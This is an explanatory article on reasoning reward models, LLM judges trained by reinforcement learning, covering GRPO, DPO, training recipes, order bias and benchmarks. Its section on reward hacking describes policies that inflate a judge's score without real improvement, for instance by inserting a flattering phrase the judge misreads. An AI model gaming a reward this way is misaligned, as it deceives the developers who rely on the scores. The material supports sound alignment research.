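# Reasoning reward models trained with reinforcement learning: benchmark gains and the policies they train

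## What is a reasoning reward model?

A reasoning reward model is a language model that grades another language model's answers and writes an analysis before giving each grade. Developers train it by reinforcement learning. The model produces many analyses, each ending in a verdict, and training raises the probability of those that ended in the correct verdict. The trained model can stand in for a human rater, either to pick the best of several answers or to supply the reward from which another model learns. The *policy* is the model whose answers are graded, and a *judge* is any reward model that gives its verdict as text.

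A program can grade some tasks by running unit tests on code or comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known result. Other tasks, such as writing a short story, have no answer key. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that rule-based checkers work only on problems with an accessible ground truth, while a learned reward model can score answers that have no reference answer or cost too much to check. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that developers still rely on feedback from people, or from a model that takes their place, for such tasks. People are too slow to grade the answers directly, since the longest training runs in that study took about five days and needed grades for more than a million answers.

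### Scalar reward models

The older solution comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from it, ask people which they prefer, and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they train the language model with reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as the reward.

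To get from "people preferred this one" to a number, the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the model so that the answers people preferred get high probabilities of winning. The model itself is an ordinary language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number and no text, hence the name *scalar reward model*.

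The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding any amount that depends only on the prompt therefore changes none of the predicted preferences, a fact that *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses heavily. A score of 7 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

### Judges that write

A scalar model doesn't use its underlying language model's ability to produce text. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) used that ability. They gave the model a maths problem and a proposed solution, asked "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and took the probability of "Yes" as the score. This is a *generative reward model*, and in its simplest form it is also a *direct judge* because it gives its verdict immediately. In a second version, the model wrote out a step-by-step check before answering,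 and the score was the average probability of "Yes" over 32 such checks.

One of their examples shows what the written check can add. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix for $10, plus two other services that cost $10 *each*, with 20% off for the bundle. The proposed solution overlooks "each", prices the bundle at $8, and concludes that he saves $42. A scalar-type verifier gave this solution 0.999 out of 1. The verifier that reasoned first recomputed the bundle at $16, flagged the step, and scored the solution 0.0015. The example is hand-picked, but the reasoning verifier also helped in aggregate. When it chose among sampled solutions to grade-school problems, the share solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

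Zhang and colleagues' model judged *pointwise*, one answer at a time. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained a *pairwise* judge, which saw two answers and picked the better one. They also moved from maths to general requests, where the correct answer is the one people prefer. In one example, a user asked for two animal species that live in the ocean. One assistant answered "Dolphin and shark", and the other listed sharks, whales and dolphins. An untrained judge called the longer list more comprehensive. The trained judge chose the short answer, on the grounds that the user had asked for two.

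Mahan and colleagues found that training a judge on preference labels nearly eliminated the benefit of reasoning on familiar data. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with the labels 52% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first and took a majority vote. After training, the direct judge and the best reasoning judge both agreed with the labels about 73 to 74% of the time, as did a scalar model. The generative judges did better than scalar models on unfamiliar data.

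The term "reasoning reward model" comes from *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which criticized scalar models as opaque and the reasoning of earlier generative judges as often superficial. It proposed treating judging as a reasoning task in its own right. No program can verify that a story is good, but if a dataset records that readers preferred story A, a program can verify that the judge said "A". *RM-R1* gave its judge a reward of +1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one. The recorded preferences thus serve as an answer key for the judge, which can then be trained with the reinforcement learning that had worked for mathematics.

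### Prompted, distilled and trained by reinforcement learning

The phrase "reasoning judge" covers models with very different histories, and much confusion in this literature comes from running them together.

A *prompted judge* is an off-the-shelf model with no training as a judge. A user shows it the answers and asks for a verdict, and it may reason at length because it does so on any task. A *distilled judge* has learned to imitate the written analyses and verdicts of a stronger model. A judge *trained by reinforcement learning* generates its own analyses and gets a reward based on the verdicts they lead to. The field adopted these approaches roughly in that order. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this progression, from prompt engineering through supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

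A reasoning reward model's accuracy can depend heavily on how it was trained. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model reason before each verdict and measured how often it matched a larger judge's labels on pairs of human-written stories. With prompting alone, it matched 60.0% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. It matched 64.7% of the time after distillation from a 32-billion-parameter model and 83.2% after reinforcement learning. The gap between the last two figures probably overstates the weakness of distillation in general, because only reinforcement learning used the judge's labels as its direct target. The distilled model instead copied analyses from a reasoning model, whose verdicts may not have agreed with the labels, since those came from a separately fine-tuned judge that writes no analyses.

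Many judges combine the methods. Chen and colleagues distilled first and then applied reinforcement learning, as did Liu and colleagues. The labels in published comparisons also do little to distinguish the methods, because papers use them differently. *RightDiff* (2026) calls prompted models "LLM-as-a-Judge" and reserves "generative reward models" for trained ones, but the results table in *RM-R1* lists prompted GPT-4o and Claude models as generative reward models.

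### Two uses of a judge

The simpler use is *best-of-n*. The policy produces n answers to a prompt, the judge rates them, and the user gets the highest-rated one. Selection doesn't change the policy, so the result can be no better than the best of the n answers.

In *policy training* the judge's verdicts change the policy itself. Two methods recur in the experiments on reasoning judges. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of G answers to the same prompt, obtains a reward for each, and computes an *advantage*:

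$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose four answers receive scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely, and leaves the middle two roughly unchanged. An earlier method, PPO, needed a second network about the size of the policy to estimate the expected reward; GRPO uses the group average instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage is entirely relative to an answer's peers. If a judge gives every answer in the group a 9, the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from the scores.

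Developers use GRPO both to train policies on a judge's scores and to train the judge itself. When they train the judge, the sampled answers are the judge's own analyses. If six of eight analyses reach the right verdict, each of those six gets an advantage of +0.58 and each of the other two gets −1.73.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no scores, only winners and losers. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a policy already contains an implied reward: apart from a term that depends on the prompt alone, it is $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which measures how much more likely the policy $\pi$ makes an answer than some reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that one can minimise directly on pairs:

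$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Each update raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, and it pushes harder where the policy's implied ranking is wrong. The original method worked through a fixed set of pairs. In *online* DPO, which Raychev and colleagues use, the policy keeps producing fresh pairs as it learns and a pairwise judge picks the winner each time.

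The reference model has a further role. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for drift,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues give the reason: the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied the penalty at every token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. It is not universal. Liu and colleagues left it out of their policy training by default because they saw no gain from it.

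### Reward hacking and the gold judge

Over-optimisation, or *reward hacking*, is when a policy raises its score from the reward model without improving by the standard the reward model was supposed to represent. It is awkward to measure because that standard is human opinion, so each measurement would need new human labels.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised policies using only a small model's scores as the reward, and evaluated the results with the gold model. This let them measure the "true" score at every step of the optimisation without consulting a human.

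The small model's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under best-of-n followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty above). The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the gain is gone. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Larger reward models and more training labels led to higher gold scores. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early: it did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

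Part of the effect comes from selecting on noise. If the small model's score equals the gold score plus a random error, choosing the highest-scoring answer partly selects for positive errors, so the gold score rises by less than expected. Under ordinary assumptions about the noise, though, the gold score would still rise. Since it fell, the small models' errors must have had some structure that optimisation could exploit.

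Switching to DPO does not avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. The paper uses GPT-4's preferences as the gold score.

Later studies reused this design, in which a *training judge* supplies the reward and a *gold judge* defines the standard. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge, with training judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on Reddit votes for stories, then used its labels to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) pairs a 70-billion-parameter gold model with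 smaller models of up to 4 billion, and finds that performance grows roughly with $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about $\log M$, raising it further doesn't improve performance, and adding labels improves it only slowly.

A drawback of this design is that "better" only means "better according to the gold judge". Raychev and colleagues report that their gold judge agrees with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, but they note that this does not establish its reliability on stories written by a trained policy. The evaluation can also be circular if the gold judge comes from the same model family as the training judges. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends a final evaluation by a judge from a different model family, by people, or by some checkable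 measure. Liu and colleagues used Qwen3 models as training judges, so they chose a gold judge from outside that family. Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 models for the gold judge, the training judges and the policies.

### Fixed answers and changing answers

A benchmark for reward models is a fixed set of answers with a reference label for each comparison. A reward model's *label accuracy* is the share of its verdicts that match those labels. During policy training, by contrast, each update shifts the policy's answers towards whatever the reward model rated highly. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the reward model therefore has to extrapolate to answers increasingly unlike those it learned from.

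Two judges could have the same label accuracy, each matching the gold judge on 83 of 100 fixed pairs, but make different kinds of mistakes. One might make its 17 mistakes more or less at random, while the other makes them whenever an answer contains a certain flattering phrase. A policy trained against the first judge gets a noisy but broadly useful signal. A policy trained against the second can learn to put the phrase in every answer, after which the judge is wrong about nearly all of them. Raychev and colleagues make the general point that where a training judge disagrees with the gold judge matters as well as how often. Liu and colleagues compared their own judges on a fixed test set and concluded that the results did not accurately reflect how well the judges worked in training.

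## How is a judge trained by reinforcement learning to reason?

With recorded preferences as an answer key, developers can train a judge as if it were a policy, and Chen and colleagues write the training objective in exactly that way. One round of training goes like this:

1. Take a prompt and two answers from a dataset that records which answer is better, and put them into a template that tells the judge to reason first and then give its verdict in a fixed format.
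2. Sample several outputs from the judge, each with its own analysis and verdict.
3. Extract each verdict with a text-matching rule and compare it with the recorded label. A right verdict earns a higher reward than a wrong one.
4. Turn the rewards into advantages with GRPO and update the judge.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, sampled five outputs for each prompt. Raychev and colleagues and Liu and colleagues sampled eight.

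Suppose five of eight verdicts are right, and a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the advantages are

$$\frac{1-0.625}{0.484} \approx +0.77 \quad\text{(right)}, \qquad \frac{0-0.625}{0.484} \approx -1.29 \quad\text{(wrong)}.$$

If only one of the eight verdicts is right, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. The judge learns nothing from a group with equal rewards, so it learns only from pairs that it gets right some of the time.

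Every word of an output gets the same advantage, so clear and muddled observations in the same analysis get equal credit. Guessing is also a bigger problem here than in mathematics, because a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, while a guessed maths answer is almost never right. The reward does not distinguish a sound analysis from a lucky one, but over many pairs training should still favour careful analyses, because they lead to the right verdict more often.

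Because GRPO normalises rewards within each group, adding the same constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. In the example above, Chen and colleagues' rewards of +1 and −1 produce the same advantages, +0.77 and −1.29, as J1's rewards of 1 and 0.

Whitehouse and colleagues tried adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts and reported slightly worse results. Accuracy fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs that tests whether answers obey detailed constraints, but rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on another small benchmark. Unless their code treated outputs without a readable verdict as a separate case, the rewards with and without this penalty are equivalent, and the differences in accuracy are mostly chance variation between training runs. Conclusions from ablations in this literature often rest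 on smaller differences.

### Where the labels come from

For tasks with known answers, the labels come from checking responses against those answers. J1's developers took 5,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and used solutions with wrong answers as the worse response in each pair. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) applied the same idea on a larger scale. Two small models answered questions from four public collections, a rule-based program marked the answers, and the developers kept pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer.

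*Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) also trained its judge on single solutions, which the judge had to mark as correct or incorrect. The labels came from reasoning models that could see the reference answer. The judge had a harder task than those models because it was not shown that answer during training.

Tasks without checkable answers need another source of labels, and the simplest is an existing collection of preferences. Chen and colleagues used a cleaned subset of Skywork Reward Preference, a public set of 80,000 pairs, and added pairs for code and maths. *Reward Reasoning Model* also used the Skywork pairs, and had GPT-4o label answers to another 80,000 prompts. A judge trained on GPT-4o's labels learns its preferences, including any mistaken ones.

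Whitehouse and colleagues avoided preference labels. They took 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had a language model distort each prompt and then answer the distorted version. A request for a poem about autumn might become a request for one about winter. The answer may be fluent, but it responds to the wrong request, so the developers can label it as worse without asking anyone to judge it.

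This teaches the judge to notice answers that miss the point, but people's preferences depend on much else. The results of the 70-billion-parameter J1 are consistent with that limitation. Training raised its accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs where one answer was verifiably correct, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on pairs labelled by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Arena votes may be hard to predict, though, since the much larger DeepSeek-R1 reached only 68.0%.

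### How the recipes differ

Some developers go straight to reinforcement learning. Whitehouse and colleagues started from ordinary instruction-tuned Llama models. *JudgeLRM* (2025) started from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and trained them only by reinforcement learning. It used the training set of an earlier judge, JudgeLM, which GPT-4 had generated, according to *Reward Reasoning Model*.

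*Reward Reasoning Model* also used no examples of judging, but its starting models had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so "no warm-up" means something different for this judge than for J1. Chen and colleagues built some versions of RM-R1 from the same kind of model and skipped their own distillation stage for those versions.

The other recipes begin with a warm-up, in which the model imitates written analyses before reinforcement learning starts. In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) wanted a model with no training in long reasoning to write analyses thousands of tokens long. They had a reasoning model write several analyses of each pair and kept the longest one that reached the right verdict, on the grounds that long analyses contain more self-correction. Long analyses also contain redundant steps, which the reinforcement learning stage is meant to remove. However,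 its reward has no term for length, so analyses get shorter only if shorter ones are right more often, whereas Zhou and colleagues included a length penalty.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge called DeepSeek-GRM. Its developers sampled analyses from an existing judge, then threw out those with wrong verdicts and any question on which every sampled analysis was right, because it was too easy. On some questions the judge almost never succeeded, so they also sampled analyses with the right answer given in the prompt. With this hint, the judge sometimes took shortcuts in its analysis, especially on reasoning tasks. Leaving out the hinted analyses lowered the warmed-up judge's average benchmark score from 68.8 to 68.0, while leaving out the unhinted ones lowered it to 67.4.

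RM-R1's warm-up data may have a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude a label and asked it to justify that label, so the analyses show how to defend a known verdict, which is a different skill from reaching an unknown one. RM-R1 is first trained in that second skill during the reinforcement learning stage.

| Judge | Starting model | Warm-up | Data for reinforcement learning | Reward | Output after or within the analysis |
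|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, instruction-tuned | None | 22,000 synthetic pairs | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | The better answer; other versions give scores |
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B to 32B, instruction-tuned | About 8,700 analyses from o3 and Claude | Public preference pairs for chat, code and maths | +1 or −1 | A rubric or a worked solution, then the better answer |
| Reward Reasoning Model | Qwen 7B and 32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | None for judging | Mixtures drawn from about 420,000 pairs | +1 or −1 | The better answer, with no ties |
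| Think-RM | Llama without reasoning training | Longest correct analysis of each pair | Preference pairs | 1 or 0; a graded version adds 0.5 | The better answer, or a strength from −3 to 3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Gemma 2 27B | Filtered analyses and general instruction data | Preference data with one or more answers per prompt | +1 or −1 | Principles and critiques, then a score from 1 to 10 for each answer |
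| Libra-RM | Qwen2.5 32B | Filtered DeepSeek-R1 outputs | Marked solutions, preference pairs and ordinary reasoning problems | 1 or 0, minus a length penalty | A score or a ranking |

The output format also shapes how a judge reasons. RM-R1 prompts the judge to classify each request as "reasoning" or "chat". For a reasoning task, the judge must solve the problem before it evaluates the answers, and for a chat task, it writes a rubric, weights each criterion and explains the weights. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained without a warm-up, adding rubrics to the prompt raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 89.5% to 90.1%, and adding the classification step raised it to 90.8%. Each gain is about as large as the sampling error on a benchmark of some 3,000 pairs.

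DeepSeek-GRM writes principles for each request and then critiques the answers against them. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained it to write principles because, in their experiment, good principles improved verdicts but models didn't reliably produce them on request. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, an untrained Gemma model scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles written by GPT-4o that had already led to correct verdicts. GPT-4o scored 76.1%, 75.9% and 77.8% under the same three conditions. The scores in the third condition are probably optimistic, because the developers used the correct labels to decide which principles to keep. Removing the principles from the finished judge lowered its average benchmark score from 69.9 to 67.5.

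### Rewards finer than right or wrong

A verdict on two answers carries only one bit of information, so a judge can guess it correctly half the time. DeepSeek-GRM can score several answers at once, which makes guessing harder. It receives a reward of +1 only if it scores the best answer strictly higher than all the others. With four answers, random scoring would succeed at most a quarter of the time. The order of the other answers doesn't affect the reward.

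Hong and colleagues trained one version of Think-RM to compare two answers on a scale from −3 to 3, where the sign shows which answer is better and the size shows by how much. A verdict that matches the label exactly earns 1, one with the right sign but the wrong size earns 0.5 no matter how far off it is, and anything else earns 0.

Liu and colleagues (2026) needed a judge that scores a single answer from 0 to 9. If the gold judge gave the score $s$ and the judge in training predicts $\hat{s}$, the reward is

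$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81},$$

where 81 is the largest possible squared error. An output without a valid score earns −1. The formula punishes near misses very lightly. When the correct score is 8, a prediction of 7 earns 0.99, a prediction of 6 earns 0.95, and even a prediction of 4 earns 0.80.

The effect of these small differences under GRPO depends on the rest of the group. Suppose that the correct score is 8 and that four outputs predict 8 while the other four predict 6. The rewards differ by only 0.05, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If one of the 6s is replaced with a malformed output that has a reward of −1, the advantages become +0.41 for the 8s, +0.33 for the remaining 6s, and −2.64 for the malformed output, so the update reinforces the wrong score almost as strongly as the correct one.

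Liu and colleagues report that 5–10% of their judge's outputs were malformed after the warm-up, for example because the text repeated itself or never ended. If those outputs were spread randomly, between a third and a little over half of all groups of eight would contain at least one at the start of training. In such groups, most of the training signal rewards producing a readable score rather than an accurate one.

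Other developers found they didn't need a reward for format. Whitehouse and colleagues tried one and saw no noticeable improvement. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference, which they attribute to the warm-up having already taught the format. For DeepSeek-GRM, Liu, Wang and colleagues instead used a larger KL penalty, which keeps the judge close to a model that already follows the format.

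### Order bias

A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes second. When Whitehouse and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, it was right 67.4% of the time with the answers in one order and 42.3% with the order reversed.

Average accuracy can hide how much a judge's verdicts depend on the order of the answers. On PPE Correctness, a larger set that pairs right and wrong answers to checkable questions, the same model scored 54.7% in one order and 54.1% in the other. But it was right in both orders on only 30.2% of pairs, where random guessing would give 25%, and swapping the answers changed its verdict on 44.1% of pairs.

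The most common remedy is to train on each pair in both orders, as Raychev and colleagues also did. A stronger one is to reward the judge only when it is right both ways round. A pointwise judge avoids the problem entirely, since it sees one answer at a time, though it can give two answers the same score. Whitehouse and colleagues compared these remedies in 8-billion-parameter judges:

| Judge | PPE Correctness: right in both orders | PPE Correctness: verdict flips or ties | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: verdict flips or ties |
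|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, untrained | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| Pairwise, trained on one random order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Pairwise, trained on both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Pairwise, with the consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |
| Pointwise, trained | 53.8% | 9.4% | 57.7% | 8.0% |

The pointwise judge was trained on the same pairs as the others, although those answers had no individual scores. It scored the two answers in each pair separately, from 0 to 10, and received a reward of 1 if the better answer got the higher score.

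The pointwise judge leads in the table partly because of how pairwise judges are scored. A pairwise judge gets no credit for a pair if its verdict changes with the order of the responses, although in ordinary use, with one order, it would be right half the time on such pairs. If a coin toss settled the pointwise judge's ties, its accuracy on PPE Correctness would be about 58.5%. The pairwise judge trained on both orders scores 59.2% in one order and 58.4% in the other, so on that test the pointwise judge is more consistent but no more accurate. On JudgeBench, the same calculation gives the pointwise judge about 62%, compared with an average of 57% for the pairwise judge, but the test is small.

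#### When a consistency bonus cancels out

Raychev and colleagues tried to reward consistency with a bonus. For each pair, they took the majority verdict among the eight outputs in each order. Each correct output earned 2 if both majorities were right and 1 otherwise. Wrong outputs earned 0.

This bonus has practically no effect. In the example with five right verdicts out of eight, doubling the reward raises the mean from 0.625 to 1.25 and the standard deviation from 0.484 to 0.968. The advantage of a right verdict is $(2-1.25)/0.968$, or +0.77, and that of a wrong verdict is −1.29, both the same as before. The only difference is negligible and comes from the tiny constant that GRPO implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Raychev and colleagues point this out and do not attribute any of their judges' gains to the bonus. If they had subtracted the mean without dividing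 by the standard deviation, the bonus would have given double weight to pairs that the judge already handled consistently.

Normalisation cancels a bonus unless the bonus varies among the correct outputs of a single group. Libra's length penalty does vary, because two correct outputs can differ in length. J1's consistency reward is 1 only when the judge is right in both orders. Whether it varies among correct outputs depends on how Whitehouse and colleagues match the outputs from one order with those from the other, which they do not state.

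If the matching was between individual outputs, the reward avoids this problem, because two correct verdicts in the same group can earn different rewards depending on whether their partners in the other order were also correct. Consider a judge that is right 90% of the time when the better answer comes first and 10% of the time when it comes second. With the plain reward and a large group, the average advantage of a right verdict exceeds that of a wrong one by 3.3 in either order. With matched outputs, the gap shrinks to about 0.35 in the judge's strong order and stays at about 3.1 in its weak order. Training would therefore concentrate on the weak order, as a remedy for order bias should.

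If they instead used majorities, as Raychev and colleagues did, every reward in the group would be zero unless the majority was right in both orders. The judge would then be trained only on pairs it already mostly got right in both orders. This also differs from the plain reward, but it seems a less promising way to remove a bias.

J1's reward seems to have had some effect. On PPE Correctness, the share of verdicts that flipped when the responses were swapped fell from 36.8% to 28.7%, while accuracy in a single order stayed about the same. The drop on JudgeBench was small enough to be due to chance.

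### What reinforcement learning adds

Three studies report enough results to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of imitating written analyses. The figures are percentages or averages of percentages and can be compared only within a row.

| Judge and test | Before judge training | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning only | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
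| RM-R1, 32B, RewardBench | 85.8 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B, average of four benchmark scores | 66.1 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 69.9 |
| Raychev and colleagues, 4B, agreement with gold judge | 60.0 | 64.7 | 83.2 | – |

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning without a warm-up produced 5.0 of the 5.6 points gained on RewardBench when it used the same prompt as the full recipe. Their conclusion that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient therefore looks too strong. The comparison with imitation is also uneven, because the imitation stage used about 9,000 examples and reinforcement learning used the full dataset.

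Other results support the warm-up more strongly. Accuracy on easy chat comparisons fell from 95.8% to 92.3% without it, but only to 95.3% with it. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the reward rose smoothly with a warm-up, but without one, training became unstable near the end and the reward dropped sharply.

Chen and colleagues also compare the two judges' analyses on a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One answer listed eleven symptoms without explanation, and the other gave a shorter list with explanations. The judge without a warm-up preferred the first answer because it was comprehensive and well organised. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40%, objected to two of the listed symptoms, and chose the second answer, which matched the label. RM-R1's rubric was better, but its medical reasoning was not entirely sound, because one of the symptoms it objected to was vision loss,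 which sickle-cell disease can cause by damaging the retina.

DeepSeek-GRM scored about the same when trained with reinforcement learning alone as with imitation alone, and about one point higher with both. Reinforcement learning helped more when the developers sampled several judgements and added up the scores. It raised the judge's score from 67.8 to 67.9 with one sampled judgement per question, and from 69.3 to 70.6 with eight. This may be because the judge's errors varied more from sample to sample after reinforcement learning, so more of them cancelled out.

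J1 can also be compared with an earlier judge, EvalPlanner. Both started from Llama models and used the same 22,000 pairs, but EvalPlanner was trained with two rounds of DPO, which learns from fixed sets of better and worse analyses, while J1 kept generating new analyses as it learned. At 8 billion parameters, J1 was more accurate on RewardBench (85.7% against 83.0%) and on RM-Bench (73.4% against 68.1%), which tests whether judges notice small errors and avoid being swayed by style. At 70 billion, the two were nearly level, with J1 half a point behind on RewardBench and 0.6 points ahead on RM-Bench. Generating new analyses during training seems to have helped the smaller model more.

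Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 23 points in Raychev and colleagues' experiment, which sets it apart from all of these results. Access to the labels is not enough to explain the gain. Distillation did not use the labels directly, but STaR, which they also tried, does use them and reached only 60.7%. In STaR, a model generates its own analyses and learns to imitate those that reach the right verdict. It learns only from these successes, while GRPO also makes the analyses behind wrong verdicts less likely and samples new analyses after every update. How long each method ran may also matter.

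Liu and colleagues saw almost the opposite. After their judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's analyses and scores, reinforcement learning helped mainly by improving formatting, with malformed outputs falling from 5–10% to under 1%. The two results are compatible because the judges had learned different things before reinforcement learning began. Liu and colleagues' judges had trained on around 164,000 examples of reasoning from the same model that supplied their labels, so they had little left to learn about its preferences. Raychev and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge had not trained on any verdicts from its gold judge, whose preferences in stories came from Reddit votes, so it could learn those preferences only through the reward.

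## How much do reasoning judges gain on reward-model benchmarks?

Developers usually report a judge's quality as its accuracy on public benchmarks. In experiments that use the same base model and preference data for each type of judge, reasoning judges beat scalar models and direct judges by roughly 1 to 8 points on average, and they gain most reliably in mathematics. However, a scalar model has the best scores reported below on the two hardest general benchmarks, and its developers trained it on several hundred times as many preference pairs as RM-R1.

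### What the tests ask

RewardBench, the first standard test of reward models, has 2,985 prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. The judge has to pick the preferred answer, so guessing scores 50%. The prompts fall into four categories (chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning), and the overall score is usually the plain average of the four.

Hong and colleagues give an example of this pairwise format. The user asks for the product ab, given that the points (0, 0), (a, 11) and (b, 37) form an equilateral triangle. One answer gives 315 and the other 363. Their judge calculated that a = 21√3 and b = 5√3, and chose 315.

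RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, maths and code. Each has a correct answer and a wrong one with a subtle error, both written in several styles, from short and plain to long and heavily formatted. On "easy" comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, on "normal" ones the styles match, and on "hard" ones the wrong answer is more elaborate. Guessing scores 50%, but a judge that prefers elaborate answers will score lower than that on the hard comparisons. In Chen and colleagues' results, INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter scalar model, scored 91.8% on the easy comparisons and 44.8% on the hard ones.

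*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes lucky guesses rarer. For nearly all of its 1,865 prompts, the judge must find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. In one group of 160 prompts, each item adds a constraint to an ordinary request, such as answering without the letter u. Only one of the four answers obeys the constraint, which a program can check. Other items test facts, maths, safety and whether an answer stays on topic. A small group of prompts has several right answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven. The judge should rate all seven above every wrong answer, with a wider gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones.

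Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. INF-ORM, for example, fell from 95.1% to 76.5%. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires three correct comparisons per item instead of one. A judge that errs on 4.9% of pairs would fail at most 14.7% of these items and so score at least 85.3%. The format therefore explains at most about 10 of the 19 points INF-ORM lost, and the rest must come from harder questions.

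Three other benchmarks appear in the comparisons below:

- **JudgeBench**, the set of 350 difficult pairs from the J1 experiments, covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.
- **PPE** (Preference Proxy Evaluations) combines PPE Correctness, which takes its questions from existing exams, with a set of human votes.
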